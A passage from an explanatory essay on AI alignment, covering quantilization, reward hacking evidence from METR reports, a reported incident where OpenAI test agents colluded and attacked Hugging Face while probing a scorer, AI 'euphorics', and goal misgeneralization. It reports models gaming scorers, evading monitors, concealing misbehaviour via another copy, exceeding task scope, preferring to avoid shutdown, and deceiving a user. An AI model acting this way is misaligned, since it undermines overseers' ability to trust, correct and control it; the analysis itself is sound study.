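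One participant in a later discussion added that people are perfect at recognizing faces but not at recognizing good worlds, so training data for values could include awful worlds that look wonderful and are labeled good. Better generalization can't fix wrong labels. Grace's analogy still supports the idea that a system can learn a rich concept from examples, but it supports the safety of an agent that mostly proposes typical plans much better than that of an agent that searches for extremes.

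### Searching less hard

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, one of several proposals for keeping an agent near typical plans. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of an AI that maximizes its stock market winnings regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as the actions people would plausibly take, ranks them by its value model, and picks at random from the top share q.

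Quantilizing gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on how the value model errs. If an action has probability p in the base distribution, the quantilizer picks it with probability at most p/q. So for any non-negative harm that the designers forgot to include, the expected harm is at most 1/q times what it would be under the base distribution. If people would pick a disastrous plan once in a million times, a quantilizer with q = 1% picks one at most once in 10,000 times.

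Under the heavy-tailed errors above, a quantilizer that picks from the top 1% of plans gets an average true value of about 1.2, even if the set of possible plans is unlimited. The highest-scoring of a million plans gets 0.06. But the quantilizer gains less when errors are harmless. With bell-curve errors, it gets about 1.9, compared with 3.4 for the best of a million. A KL penalty restricts only an average, while a quantilizer limits how much likelier each answer can become. With q = 1%, it can't make any answer more than 100 times likelier, which rules out an increase by a factor of 47 million. Best-of-n has the same limit with q = 1/n, so it becomes riskier as n grows.

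The guarantee depends on the quality of the base distribution. If 1% of ordinary plans would be disastrous in the hands of a powerful agent, a quantilizer with q = 1% may pick only those. The guarantee also weakens over a series of decisions. Picking from the top 1% ten times in a row could make a particular disastrous sequence up to 10²⁰ times likelier, so the designers would have to apply the limit to whole plans. A commenter on Turner's essay objected that quantilization lets designers trade capability against safety but doesn't solve the problem, since somebody still has to supply a good distribution of plans.

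Softened maximization replaces the cut-off with a gradual preference. The agent picks a plan with probability proportional to its base probability times e^(k × score), as the railway agent did. This distribution also maximizes k times the expected score minus the KL divergence from the base distribution, so it has the same weakness as a KL penalty. With heavy-tailed scores, the extreme plans dominate however small k is. With better-behaved scores, a moderate k can help. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any limit on the information in the objective, there is some objective and some value of k that do better than acting without information, provided that some of the best uninformed policies are sometimes better than others. This result, which they call Goldilocks' law, gives no method for finding the right k, and the improvement it guarantees may be tiny.

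Another commenter thought that a capable agent would have to soften its choices anyway, because predictions of the far future are so uncertain that always picking the highest estimate would select for noise. He argued that as the planning horizon lengthens, this uncertainty makes small errors in the agent's values matter less, and that they don't grow until they ruin everything. He also argued that almost any agent would converge on "empowerment", roughly keeping the ability to influence what happens next.

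Dai replied that softening the rule wouldn't change the basic argument. Suppose an AI with flawed values considers whether to let people shut it down. It expects far more of what it values if it stays on, so the softened rule gives staying on a probability of almost 1. If the scores differ by 20 and k is 1, the odds are nearly 500 million to one. The commenter answered that Dai's example assumed the designers had already failed. But the example needs only a flaw large enough for the AI to prefer staying on, and an agent that seeks to keep its influence over the future has a reason to prefer that whatever its other values are. Uncertainty about the far future also does nothing about errors the agent can exploit soon, such as the diamond agent getting its tray of liemonds by the end of the week.

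## Whether agents seek or avoid inputs that fool an evaluator

The theorems about small errors concern what a strong search could reach, not whether a capable agent would want to reach it. Turner expects such an agent to recognise and avoid plans that would fool its own evaluations. Nobody can test this yet on a planner far more capable than people, but current language models give some idea of how capable systems behave around evaluators that make mistakes. The evaluator is sometimes a scoring program outside the model and sometimes the model's own preferences.

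### Scorers outside the model

An AI system is reward hacking when it gets a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own, reports many cases from tests of programming and AI research in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). Most of its examples come from o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. In these cases, o3 tried to get a passing score by exploiting the reference answer or the scorer, without doing the work.

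o3 got around the scoring function in 0.7% of runs on a large suite of software tasks. On a set of AI research tasks it did so more than 43 times as often, including in every run of one task. METR suggests this may be because the whole scoring function was visible on the research tasks, which made o3 more likely to think of a way around it. This is what we would expect if, as Turner thinks, an agent's plans depend on what it has been learning about. But the research tasks were also harder, and METR ran the model in a different software setup, so either could explain some of the difference.

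Unlike the robot arm that flipped its block, o3 could often tell what its designers intended. After it produced one cheating plan, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its cheating was what the user wanted. METR also tried asking o3 to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended. o3 planned to cheat in 95% of runs with this instruction and 80% without it, according to the rates reprinted in MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026). With 20 runs for each prompt, the difference could be chance, but the instruction clearly didn't help. o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt presented the task as real scientific work with real consequences, though METR thought the model could probably tell that the story was contrived.

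Human testers do the same tasks for METR and earn more for better scores. METR knows of only one who cheated in this way. A few started their clocks late, a simpler trick that isn't available to models, so the comparison may slightly understate people's tendency to cheat.

A year later, cheating had made one of METR's main measurements almost useless. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, the estimate in METR (2026) depended on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

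| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the tasks' reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. It detected a higher rate of cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested in the same setup. OpenAI also told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR says that prompts and task wording affect how often models cheat. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR reports that the review changed none of its conclusions.

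GPT-5.6 Sol is more capable than o3 but showed no more restraint. This compares only two models, both from OpenAI, so the result may reflect how OpenAI trained them more than any general effect of capability.

### The agents that studied a scorer

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two employees of METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI reviewing the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed mainly motivated by understanding how the test's scorer worked, not by stealing the answers.

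OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those joined the attack. The agents that first looked for a way to cheat had usually received an impossible task by mistake. They soon had the answers they needed to pass, but they believed the scorer would also check whether they had obtained them legitimately. So they tried to learn how it judged this and how to make an illegitimate pass look real. As far as METR could establish, OpenAI had never built that check, and the answers alone would have been accepted.

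Most of this effort therefore went into beating an evaluator that existed only in the agents' model of the test. Turner's evaluation-child also studies his mental model of his mother, but he finds a flaw in it that gives him an easy ten million. The agents overestimated how strict the scorer was, so they took on a much larger and more harmful project than cheating required.

The agents' recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside the scope of their tasks and joined anyway, though at least one judged it malicious and stayed out. METR's investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read over a thousand very long transcripts. They also looked only at agents that had found the shared message board, so their findings are weak evidence of how the other agents behaved on the same impossible tasks.

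### Grader-optimizers or a habit of cheating

The agents in the July incident behaved like Turner's grader-optimizers while the test lasted, because they judged plans by whether the scorer would accept them. On the tasks where it knew it was cheating, o3 did the same. It is much harder to establish whether getting a good grade was their final aim, as the full definition requires.

METR points out that a model gets no reward for its score in these tests. But the tests resemble the environments in which developers train models with rewards, so cheating on them is evidence of what that training taught. Models sometimes try to cheat where it makes no sense. On one programming task, the agent often assumed that the answers were within reach and tried to read them, though there were none to read. METR counted this as reward hacking because training seemed a likely source of the behaviour.

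This looks like the habit of searching for flaws that one participant in the liemond debate predicted, although he was talking about the agent's own value network. The agent here may instead have misread the task. Still, an agent that looks for a loophole where none exists seems to have learned a general tendency to look for loopholes, not just a list of tricks.

Some of the agents in July also ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks so that the others could learn more about the scorer. An agent that cared only about its own grade would have had no reason to do this. Perhaps they cared about passing as a group, or had picked up a habit of cooperation from human text. As far as METR could detect, o3 worked honestly on more than 99% of the ordinary software tasks. At most, I would conclude that rewards from a fallible scorer can teach a model to treat the score as the goal in settings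 that resemble its training.

METR warns that if developers penalise the cheating they catch, they reward models for cheating in ways the monitor misses. It cites experiments in which strong training pressure led models to evade the monitor rather than stop cheating. In that case, the training process itself searches for inputs that fool an evaluator.

These cases don't refute Turner's prediction about reflective agents, because o3 was fooling an outside grader and was not fooled itself. Turner would expect an agent trained to please an outside grader to exploit it. But the cases do remove one reason for optimism, since they show that a model can recognize that an input fools its evaluator and still use it, depending on its goals.

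### Inferring what a model prefers

Evidence about a model's own evaluations is scarcer. The most detailed comes from *AI Wellbeing* (2026), a study of 56 models by Richard Ren and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety. They measured what they call functional wellbeing, the degree to which a model behaves as though some experiences are good for it and others bad. They took no position on whether models are conscious.

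Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, describes the central procedure:

1. The researchers collected conversations between users and models on several hundred kinds of subject, from clerical chores to attempts to break a model's safety rules.
2. They put two of these in front of a model, laid out as though it had taken part in both.
3. They asked which of the two experiences had made it happier or less sad, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer.
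4. After many such choices, they fitted a utility to each experience.

The fit uses a model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in the 1920s. Each experience has an average value μ and a spread σ, which allows for the model valuing the same thing somewhat differently each time. If Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve, then in its usual form

P(A chosen over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

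The published utilities are +0.70 for coding and debugging and −0.33 for tedious tasks. If each utility had a spread of 1, the model would choose coding about 77% of the time. A user sharing good personal news scored +2.30 and a user trying to break the safety rules scored −1.63, so with the same spreads the model would choose the good news 99.7% of the time. The attempt to break the rules scored lower than a user in crisis (−1.34).

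Ren and colleagues also asked models to rate single experiences from 1 to 7. Across 42 models, the ratings had an average correlation of 0.47 with the fitted utilities, and the agreement was better in larger models. In twelve open-weight models, a simple readout of internal activity correctly predicted 82.9% of the choices, compared with 84.6% for the fitted utilities. Models that had a tool for ending a conversation tended to use it more in conversations with low utility.

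Williams is cautious about that last result because the correlation was much stronger in some models than in others, and because a model that had learned to regard certain topics as inappropriate might both end such conversations and report that they made it sad. He also cites a 2026 experiment by Gilg and colleagues that tested whether an internal measure of preference causes choices. They found a pattern of activity that tracked how much a model liked each of several tasks. Strengthening the pattern made one model choose tasks it would not otherwise have chosen, but did nothing in a larger model, and removing it left ordinary choices almost unchanged. So language models seem to contain something like a value model, but it is at most part of what decides their behaviour.

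### Euphorics

Ren and colleagues then searched for the inputs a model would most prefer, which they call euphorics. They used only the forced choices as a signal and made three kinds of euphorics.

For text, the researchers used reinforcement learning to produce strings that a model would favour as strongly as possible in a hypothetical comparison. The string for Qwen 2.5 72B, an open model from Alibaba, describes warm sunlight through leaves, children laughing nearby, fresh bread and a loved one's hand. For images, they started with random noise and repeatedly adjusted the pixels in whatever direction raised the model's preference. The same technique can make an image classifier label a picture of a school bus as an ostrich. They also made soft prompts, which are sequences of numbers that replace words in the model's input and needn't correspond to readable text.

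*AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), a walkthrough of the study, reports that for one image model the utility of the noise started at about −2, passed that of the best natural image after about 75 steps and levelled off near +4.5. People see static in the finished images, but the models described kittens, baby pandas, a woman holding a laughing baby, and a Buddha in a garden.

The images changed measures that nobody had optimised. The models' ratings of their own happiness rose from 5.3 to 6.5 out of 7, and their free writing became more cheerful. On the study's standard set of conversations, the share counted as positive rose from 79.3% to 96.3%. Scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and following instructions barely changed, so the images had not simply confused the models. An image made for one model had little or no effect on another.

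In a joint ranking of 644 written descriptions and 30 images, the euphoric images placed above at least 97% of the descriptions, including "cancer is cured". The text strings produced similar results. The Center for AI Safety's *New Research on AI Wellbeing* reports that models preferred inputs about cosy afternoons to curing cancer, and in some contrived tests they chose the euphoric string over saving a human life. Ren and colleagues also reversed the method to make inputs that models dislike, and some models preferred a large nuclear war to one of these inputs. The researchers discourage others from extending that work without broad agreement. The Center for AI Safety concludes that maximising what models prefer would probably not give people an outcome they want.

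These scores matter for the argument about learned values because they lie so far outside the ordinary range. A search with access to a model's internals quickly found inputs that the model rated above every real picture and nearly every good event in the comparison. If a planner ranked its plans by such preferences and could reach these inputs, it would choose them over curing cancer.

### Mistakes or preferences

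It is unclear whether a euphoric image is an error by the model's own standards, though most people would call it one.

The model partly misperceives the images. It reports kittens in what is only static, so if it likes kittens, choosing the static doesn't get it any. But misperception doesn't explain everything, because real photographs of pleasant things scored lower than the noise. The way the model values images must also respond too strongly to patterns that no photograph contains.

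The text strings are harder to dismiss because the model reads an accurate description of a pleasant afternoon. It may have understood the question differently than the researchers intended. A woman who says she would rather have a lovely afternoon than hear that doctors have cured cancer may be comparing two experiences, and would still choose the cure if it were up to her. This explanation is less plausible for the tests that made the model choose between a string and saving a life, though a model may not treat a contrived choice as a real one.

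A choice counts as an error by the agent's own standards only if the agent would disown it after reflection. Self-reports and cheerful writing can't establish this, because the model produces them while the euphoric is in its context. Alcohol similarly raises both a person's mood and his confidence in his driving. Ren and colleagues reasonably take the agreement between measures as a sign of a single underlying preference, but a preference that shows up in every measure may still be one the agent would rather not have.

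A model's apparent likes may also not be its own. In *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks* (Gioino, 2026), the philosopher Jeff Sebo asked whether the system is expressing its own feelings or playing a character, by representing what a helpful assistant would feel. Training rewards a model for sounding grateful when a user thanks it, and that may be enough to explain much of what the study measured. Ren answered that models also show some traits that developers are unlikely to have trained, such as preferring a smaller sum of money now to a larger one later. Williams describes a related finding by Anthropic researchers that Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses the same internal representations of emotion for itself, the user and characters in a story. If a model's likes belong to a character, the standard by which a euphoric is a mistake also belongs to the character and may change with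 the next prompt.

*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) suggests checking whether several measures agree, and whether a supposed state predicts behaviour outside the setting that produced it. Euphorics do well on the first check. The evidence on the second comes from an experiment in which models chose among four options that looked alike but led to different pools of images: euphoric, pleasant natural, unpleasant natural, or made to be disliked. Each model had to try every option over four rounds before choosing freely. Over 100 rounds, three models chose the euphoric option 61%, 78% and 82% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from random choice.

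Models return to a euphoric image once they have seen it, but this doesn't show that they would search for one. The researchers found the images using access to the models' weights, then placed them where the models were bound to see them. Returning to the images also had no downside for the models, so even a careful agent had no reason to avoid them.

In another experiment, the researchers offered the images as a reward for complying with unsafe requests, which the models had learned to refuse. Compliance was highest with the euphoric images, but usually by no more than 10 percentage points, and in most cases by less than 5. The images therefore mostly did not override the models' training to refuse. Williams notes that neither this study nor two others he examined tested whether models act to change their own internal states, as a person does by taking a painkiller. That is the behaviour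 one would look for in an agent that pursues its own high scores.

### Gulls, gamblers and Odysseus

Animals are vulnerable to something very like euphorics. Herring gull chicks peck at the red spot on a parent's bill to be fed, and the biologist Niko Tinbergen found that they peck more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a realistic model of a gull's head. An oystercatcher will try to sit on a giant artificial egg and ignore its own. In Australia, male jewel beetles have tried to mate with discarded beer bottles, whose shiny brown glass resembles an enormous female.

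Biologists call these supernormal stimuli. They show that evaluators other than neural networks can be fooled, even by someone who can't compute which way to move each pixel. The chick's response worked well on every bill its ancestors had met, but none of them had ever met a striped rod. Tinbergen made the rod, though. No gull went looking for one, and few natural objects could have misled a chick so badly.

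People do make things that fool human evaluation. They refine opium into heroin and build slot machines, and companies search for what customers like most by testing sweets on them and keeping the recipes that sell best. Often the person who gets hooked isn't the one who did the searching, which supports Turner's view that most human self-deception has an opponent behind it. But some drug users are chemists, so Dai's reply about people who honestly reason their way into strange ideologies applies to drugs too.

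Addiction also shows how little we can infer from repeated choice. Someone can want a drug badly, get it, and hardly enjoy it. Williams cites research on mammals in which wanting and liking depend on different brain networks and can occur separately. An addict can tell us that he wishes he didn't want the drug, and we have reasons to believe him, such as the money he spends on treatment. We have no comparable evidence about whether a model that picks the euphoric option 82 times in 100 wishes it didn't want that option.

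The best human evidence for Turner's view is self-binding, in which people foresee that an experience would distort their judgement and guard against it while they can still think clearly. Odysseus wanted to hear the Sirens but knew their song would make him steer for the rocks, so he had his crew tie him to the mast before they came within earshot. Gamblers ask casinos to bar them. Many people never try heroin because they expect they would like it too much. So at least one kind of capable agent protects its values in the way Turner describes.

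Self-binding requires a warning, though. Circe had told Odysseus about the Sirens, and we know about heroin because it ruined other people. An agent in unfamiliar territory may have nobody to learn from, and the bad plans on Wall looked as good as the successful ones by every score that used only the predicted outcome. Self-binding also requires a period before the temptation when the agent's judgement is sound. Odysseus had such a period, but a gull whose idea of a bill fits a striped rod better than a real bill never did, and neither did a diamond agent whose concept of diamond has always included liemonds.

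People also don't resist every stimulus that fools their evolved tastes. A liking for sweetness was useful to our ancestors because sweet foods supplied calories. Someone who puts artificial sweetener in her coffee knows that it has almost none, but she keeps using it because she only wants the taste.

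## Whether misgeneralized goals and extreme solutions are one failure

A diamond agent can end up with a heap of liemonds because it moved to a town full of them, or because its planner worked out how to make them at home. Researchers have mostly studied the move as goal misgeneralization and the planner's discovery as edge instantiation or exploitation by search. If these are the same failure, one kind of test could warn of both and one remedy might fix both, but if they are different, an agent could pass every test for one and still have the other.

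### One inequality for both

Suppose a planner compares a set of plans. Let a be the plan it picks, which has the highest learned score, and let b be the plan in the set that is worth most to the designers. In the earlier notation, V(W(p)) is the agent's score for a plan and U(p) is its worth to the designers. Getting a instead of b costs the designers U(b) − U(a), which we can split into three parts:

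U(b) − U(a) = [U(b) − V(W(b))] + [V(W(b)) − V(W(a))] + [V(W(a)) − U(a)]

The planner picked a, so a's score is at least as high as b's and the middle bracket is zero or negative. Dropping it gives

U(b) − U(a) ≤ [U(b) − V(W(b))] + [V(W(a)) − U(a)]

The designers therefore lose at most the amount by which the agent underrates the best plan, plus the amount by which it overrates the plan it picks. This assumes only that the planner prefers the plan with the higher score, as real planners do. In all 82 problems from the Wall and Cube tasks where Tian and colleagues could compare a failing plan with an earlier successful one, the failing plan had the better predicted score.

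In the liemond example, b is the trip to the mine, which the agent correctly scores at 100, and a is the plan to make 100,000 liemonds. The agent overrates a by 100,000, so the inequality allows a loss of up to 100,000. The actual loss is 100, because the designers could never have got more than 100 diamonds.

Suppose the agent is at home and its planner compares a thousand plans, none of which involves liemonds. It picks the mine and the designers lose nothing. If the engineers move the agent to a town with liemonds lying in the street, one of its thousand plans will be to pick them up, and the amount by which it overrates its chosen plan will jump from zero to a huge number. If the engineers instead leave the agent at home and let it compare a million plans, one of them may use a furnace to make liemonds, and if so the same jump follows. The inequality holds regardless of how the liemond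 plan came to be among those compared, which is the best argument that there is only one failure.

But the inequality only sets an upper limit on the loss. In the bell-curve example, the overrating grew as the search got longer, but the designers still did better.

### Search as a change of surroundings

Some researchers go further and describe strong search as a kind of new environment. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 work on the theory of deep learning, treats reward hacking as distribution shift, in which a model receives inputs unlike those it learned from. The same work defines a reward model's generalization gap as the difference between how well it predicts preferences on its training data and how well it predicts them on the optimized system's answers. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) makes a similar point about planners. The optimizer keeps returning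 to action sequences on which the learned model's error happens to be favourable, so it can lower the predicted cost while moving away from anything in the training data.

An agent can also change its surroundings by becoming more capable. Shah and colleagues had an agent learn continuously on a small grid with up to ten trees, where it earned one point for each tree it chopped. Trees grew back faster when more of them were standing. By their formula, the chance of a new tree at each step was about 29% with nine trees left, 17% with three and one in a million with none. At first the agent was so clumsy that any improvement in chopping raised its reward. It then became good enough to cut down every tree in most copies of the environment, and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. The agent's own skill, not a move to a new environment, created the situation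 in which "chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably" required different behavior.

Still, a search can find errors among familiar inputs. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a scorer can be badly wrong about ordinary outputs. If it rewards length without properly checking correctness, an optimizer only has to produce more of the long answers that the original system sometimes gave. In Tian's experiments with the Cube task, only 3% of the planned actions fell outside the range of the training data, and 95% of the failing plans had a predicted end state as close to the training data as a real image would be. The failing plans may still have combined ordinary actions in an unfamiliar way, so distribution shift describes many of these failures, but not obviously all of them.

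### Wrong goals in ordinary places

The case for two failures starts from agents that go wrong without extreme inputs or strong search. The best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left of each level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 automatically generated levels that always had the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged enemies and obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

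A coin in the middle of a level looks like every other coin the agent has seen, and no procedure searched for a position that would fool the agent, so the coin is not an adversarial input. The agent was also a network that turned images directly into actions, without a separate planner.

The agent did have a critic, which gave much higher values to states at the end of the level, with no discernible difference when a coin was visible. To see whether the actor and the critic had learned the same wrong goal, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable. The critic's value was highest just to the left of the wall, but the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. So the critic valued being at the wall, the actor had a habit of moving right, and neither was responding to the coin. Participants in the liemond debate disagreed about whether an actor inherits its critic's errors.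 This actor learned a different error, and a planner that used the critic's scores would presumably have stopped at the wall.

Shah and colleagues describe an unintended case. Other researchers had trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in an order that it didn't know at the start of each game. A partner bot that visited them in the correct order was often present, and the agent learned to follow it. When paired with a partner that always went in the wrong order, the agent followed that one too, and did far worse than an agent moving at random. It could see its score falling, which was enough information to notice the mistake, but in training a partner had never been wrong.

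In another experiment, Shah and colleagues changed only the length of the game between training and testing. An agent on a small grid earned a point for each apple and lost one whenever a monster caught it, and it could pick up shields that destroyed monsters. They trained it on games of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always around, so collecting shields made sense. In 200-step games, the agent often destroyed all the monsters early, but it kept collecting shields, which were now useless, and ate fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step games.

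One might object that these agents have no explicit planner, so they fall outside the argument about search. But an agent with a planner can have a wrong goal too, and needs hardly any search to act on it. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learns how Alice chooses flights from two of her past bookings. She dislikes cost, stops and night flights. In both cases she took the only non-stop flight, which was also a night flight. The assistant looks for weights that explain her choices:

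| | Each unit of cost | Each stop | Night flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's true weights | −1 | −5 | −3 |
| The assistant's learned weights | +1 | −5 | +2 |

Both sets of weights predict both bookings correctly. Now suppose the next list has just two non-stop flights, a day flight that costs 3 and a night flight that costs 9. Alice would score them at −3 and −12. The assistant scores them at 3 and 11, so it books the night flight. Alice loses 9 points, within the limit of 17 that the inequality gives. The assistant compared only two flights, and both were ordinary.

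Wrong goals of this kind also tend to be consistent, which makes them look less like scattered errors that a search might come across. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of a certain shape and colour in mazes, with one goal object at a time. They then tested each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. Training had not taught the agents how to choose between two objects. But when each object was given a score based on some of an agent's choices, the scores correctly predicted the agent's preference in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour, although in a similar test by Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

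### Extreme solutions with nothing learned wrongly

Edge instantiation can also occur when goal misgeneralization is impossible. If engineers hand-code the rule "one point for each separate piece of diamond" and the agent's world model is perfect, the agent has no learned concept that could be wrong. It still chooses diamond dust, because a kilogram of diamond makes 5,000 one-carat stones or a billion one-microgram grains.

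Langosco and colleagues tell such cases apart by how well the system scores on the objective its designers wrote. A system given the wrong objective scores highly while behaving in a way the designers didn't intend. A system whose goal has misgeneralized scores poorly because it is pursuing something else. By this test, the CoinRun agent's goal misgeneralized, since it missed the coin and earned nothing, while the agent with the heap of dust was given the wrong objective, since it gets a record score.

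The gap in the inequality can therefore come from two places. Write D(p) for the score that the designers' own written objective would give a plan's real consequences. Then the agent's error is

e(p) = [V(W(p)) − D(p)] + [D(p) − U(p)]

Misgeneralized goals and errors in the world model both make the agent's score differ from the written objective. The diamond dust is a case where the written objective itself differs from what the designers want. Shah and colleagues make the same distinction in terms of "wishes", "blueprint" and "behaviour". Most of the extreme solutions discussed so far, such as the planner's liemond, involve a learned value model that is wrong somewhere, so they belong with the misgeneralized goals. The categories can overlap because an extreme solution is defined by how the agent arrives at it and a misgeneralized goal by where the error came from.

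In practice it can be hard to tell which difference is to blame. Shah and colleagues discuss a case in which InstructGPT, a language model OpenAI had trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on robbing a grocery store. If the people who rated its answers would have preferred a polite refusal, the goal misgeneralized. But OpenAI had told them to put helpfulness first during training, so they might have rated the advice highly, in which case the ratings were at fault. One of the model's developers guessed that the ratings of such answers had been quite noisy.

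### Four points of comparison

The table compares a clear case of each failure, where the two look most distinct. The mixed cases that follow make some of the differences less clear.

| | Misgeneralized goal | Extreme solution |
|---|---|---|
| When does it appear? | As soon as the surroundings separate the wrong goal from the intended one | When the agent can find and carry out plans at the extremes |
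| Does it grow with search? | It needs little search, but search can make it worse | Often, though some planners get better |
| Does more varied training data remove it? | Often, if the data include the right situations | Not if the objective itself allows it |
| Would the agent call it an error? | Usually not | Sometimes |

The clearest difference is when the failures appear. A CoinRun agent fails in the first level where the coin has been moved. A planner with a slightly wrong value model may behave well for years and fail only after it gets more computing power, so tests on the weaker version would have missed the problem. But the tree-chopping agent is an example of both, because it got into trouble by becoming more capable, and the trouble came from a goal that had been good enough until then.

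The amount of search also doesn't separate the two neatly. With two flights on the list, Alice's assistant takes the expensive one. If it searched every airline in the world, it would find her the most expensive non-stop night flight on sale. More search makes this failure much worse, even though it was there from the start. Langosco and colleagues make a similar point about capability. An agent that can't do anything sensible in a new environment risks only accidents, whereas one that competently pursues a wrong goal can reach arbitrarily bad states. More search doesn't always lead to extreme solutions, though. In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026), a wider search raised success even though the score used to rank plans stayed the same. When the search was wide, picking one of the final candidates at random worked about as well as picking the best-scoring one.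 This suggests that the search had already gathered mostly good plans, and that the score's errors no longer mattered much.

There is better evidence that varied training data helps with misgeneralized goals. When just 2% of the CoinRun training levels had the coin in a random place, the agent went for the coin much more reliably. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins only in the last fifth of the level learned to collect them anywhere.

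The required share varies, however. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was nearly always in the top left corner of a maze, and varied how often it was somewhere else. When they sampled levels at random, the mouse learned to run to the corner and ignore the cheese until about 10% of levels had the cheese elsewhere. In a version where the cheese usually sat on a dish, about 1% was enough. They explain that a mouse that always runs to the corner loses almost nothing if the cheese is almost always there. For example, suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and training stops within 0.01 of the best possible average. If only 0.5% of levels have the cheese elsewhere, that mouse may count as fully trained.

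They therefore had a second program look for levels on which the mouse had high regret, meaning it scored far below the best possible, and trained the mouse on those. They prove that if training gets within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret, the mouse will score within ε of the best possible average on any mixture of the levels. All the methods of this kind worked in the corner maze when the cheese was moved in only 1% of levels. The most advanced version still worked when the cheese was moved in one level in 100,000, but it calculated the best possible score for each level exactly, which is rarely possible outside a simple game. In a harder game with keys and chests, one version that had to estimate this score did worse than random sampling.

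This remedy searches for the agent's failures to fix its goal. It supports the view that misgeneralized goals and extreme solutions are related, since the mouse's wrong goal is a weak point that an adversary can find. But the guarantee assumes that the designers' reward is correct in every level the adversary produces. If they had rewarded the mouse for each piece of cheese, the adversary would have found nothing wrong with a mouse that crumbled the cheese to get more reward. Even after nine rounds of training against attackers, a Go program had weaknesses that new attackers could exploit, so the remedy is much less reliable when there are too many possible situations to cover.

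The timing of the varied data also matters. In Brown and Young's experiment, values that agents learned in their first stage of training survived a second stage with a different goal. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued that feature more and learned less about the others. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) reports a similar effect in language models. Models trained on questions whose correct answer was always option A learned to favour that position rather than the right answer, though every training example was factually correct. Continued training on unbiased questions reversed the habit, but unevenly.

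Whether the agent would call the result an error depends on its own standard. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that arranged Alice's social life before the COVID pandemic and learned the goal "book restaurants" when it should have learned to book what she preferred. During the pandemic it knows that she would rather have a video call, but it falsely tells her that vaccinated people can't catch the disease so that she will agree to go out. By its own standard, it has done well. The agent with the hand-written rule about pieces of diamond would also judge its dust a success. A planner on Wall that could reflect would reject its plan, because it wanted to be on the other side of the wall, and the agent that cares about carbon would reject its liemonds. So extreme solutions are sometimes mistakes that the agent could catch, and misgeneralized goals seldom are, although a reflective agent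 might discover that a habit it had acquired doesn't serve anything it cares about.

### Unreliable features and adversarial inputs

The same dispute has gone on for longer over image classifiers. Shah and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies, deliberately choosing only wolf pictures with snow in them. The classifier learned to detect snow. Langosco and colleagues compare goal misgeneralization to this kind of reliance on unreliable features, since in both cases a system does well on familiar data and competently does the wrong thing on other data.

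They add that adversarial inputs make it hard to tell whether a classifier lacks ability or has the wrong goal. They cite Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who argued in a 2019 paper that many adversarial inputs exploit patterns that people don't notice but that do predict the right label in the training data. On that account, a classifier fooled by such an input is doing what it learned to do, and the input contains an extreme form of a feature the classifier always relied on. The snow detector would mistake a husky photographed in winter for a wolf without any search, and because of the same flaw, a search for the image it rates most wolf-like might end with a blank field of snow.

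Langosco and colleagues nevertheless regard goal misgeneralization as a natural category with distinct causes and problems, "much like adversarial robustness failures". They argue that ability and goals can be told apart in reinforcement learning, because ability roughly corresponds to understanding how the environment works, and goals to understanding what earns reward. They checked their formal definition on simulated paths through a grid. It gave a probability above 99.9% that a path to the wrong square came from a goal-directed agent, and about 7% for a path that mostly wandered at random. The definition separates a wrong goal from a lack of ability, but it would not separate a wrong goal from an extreme solution, since an agent that grinds diamonds to dust is also goal-directed.

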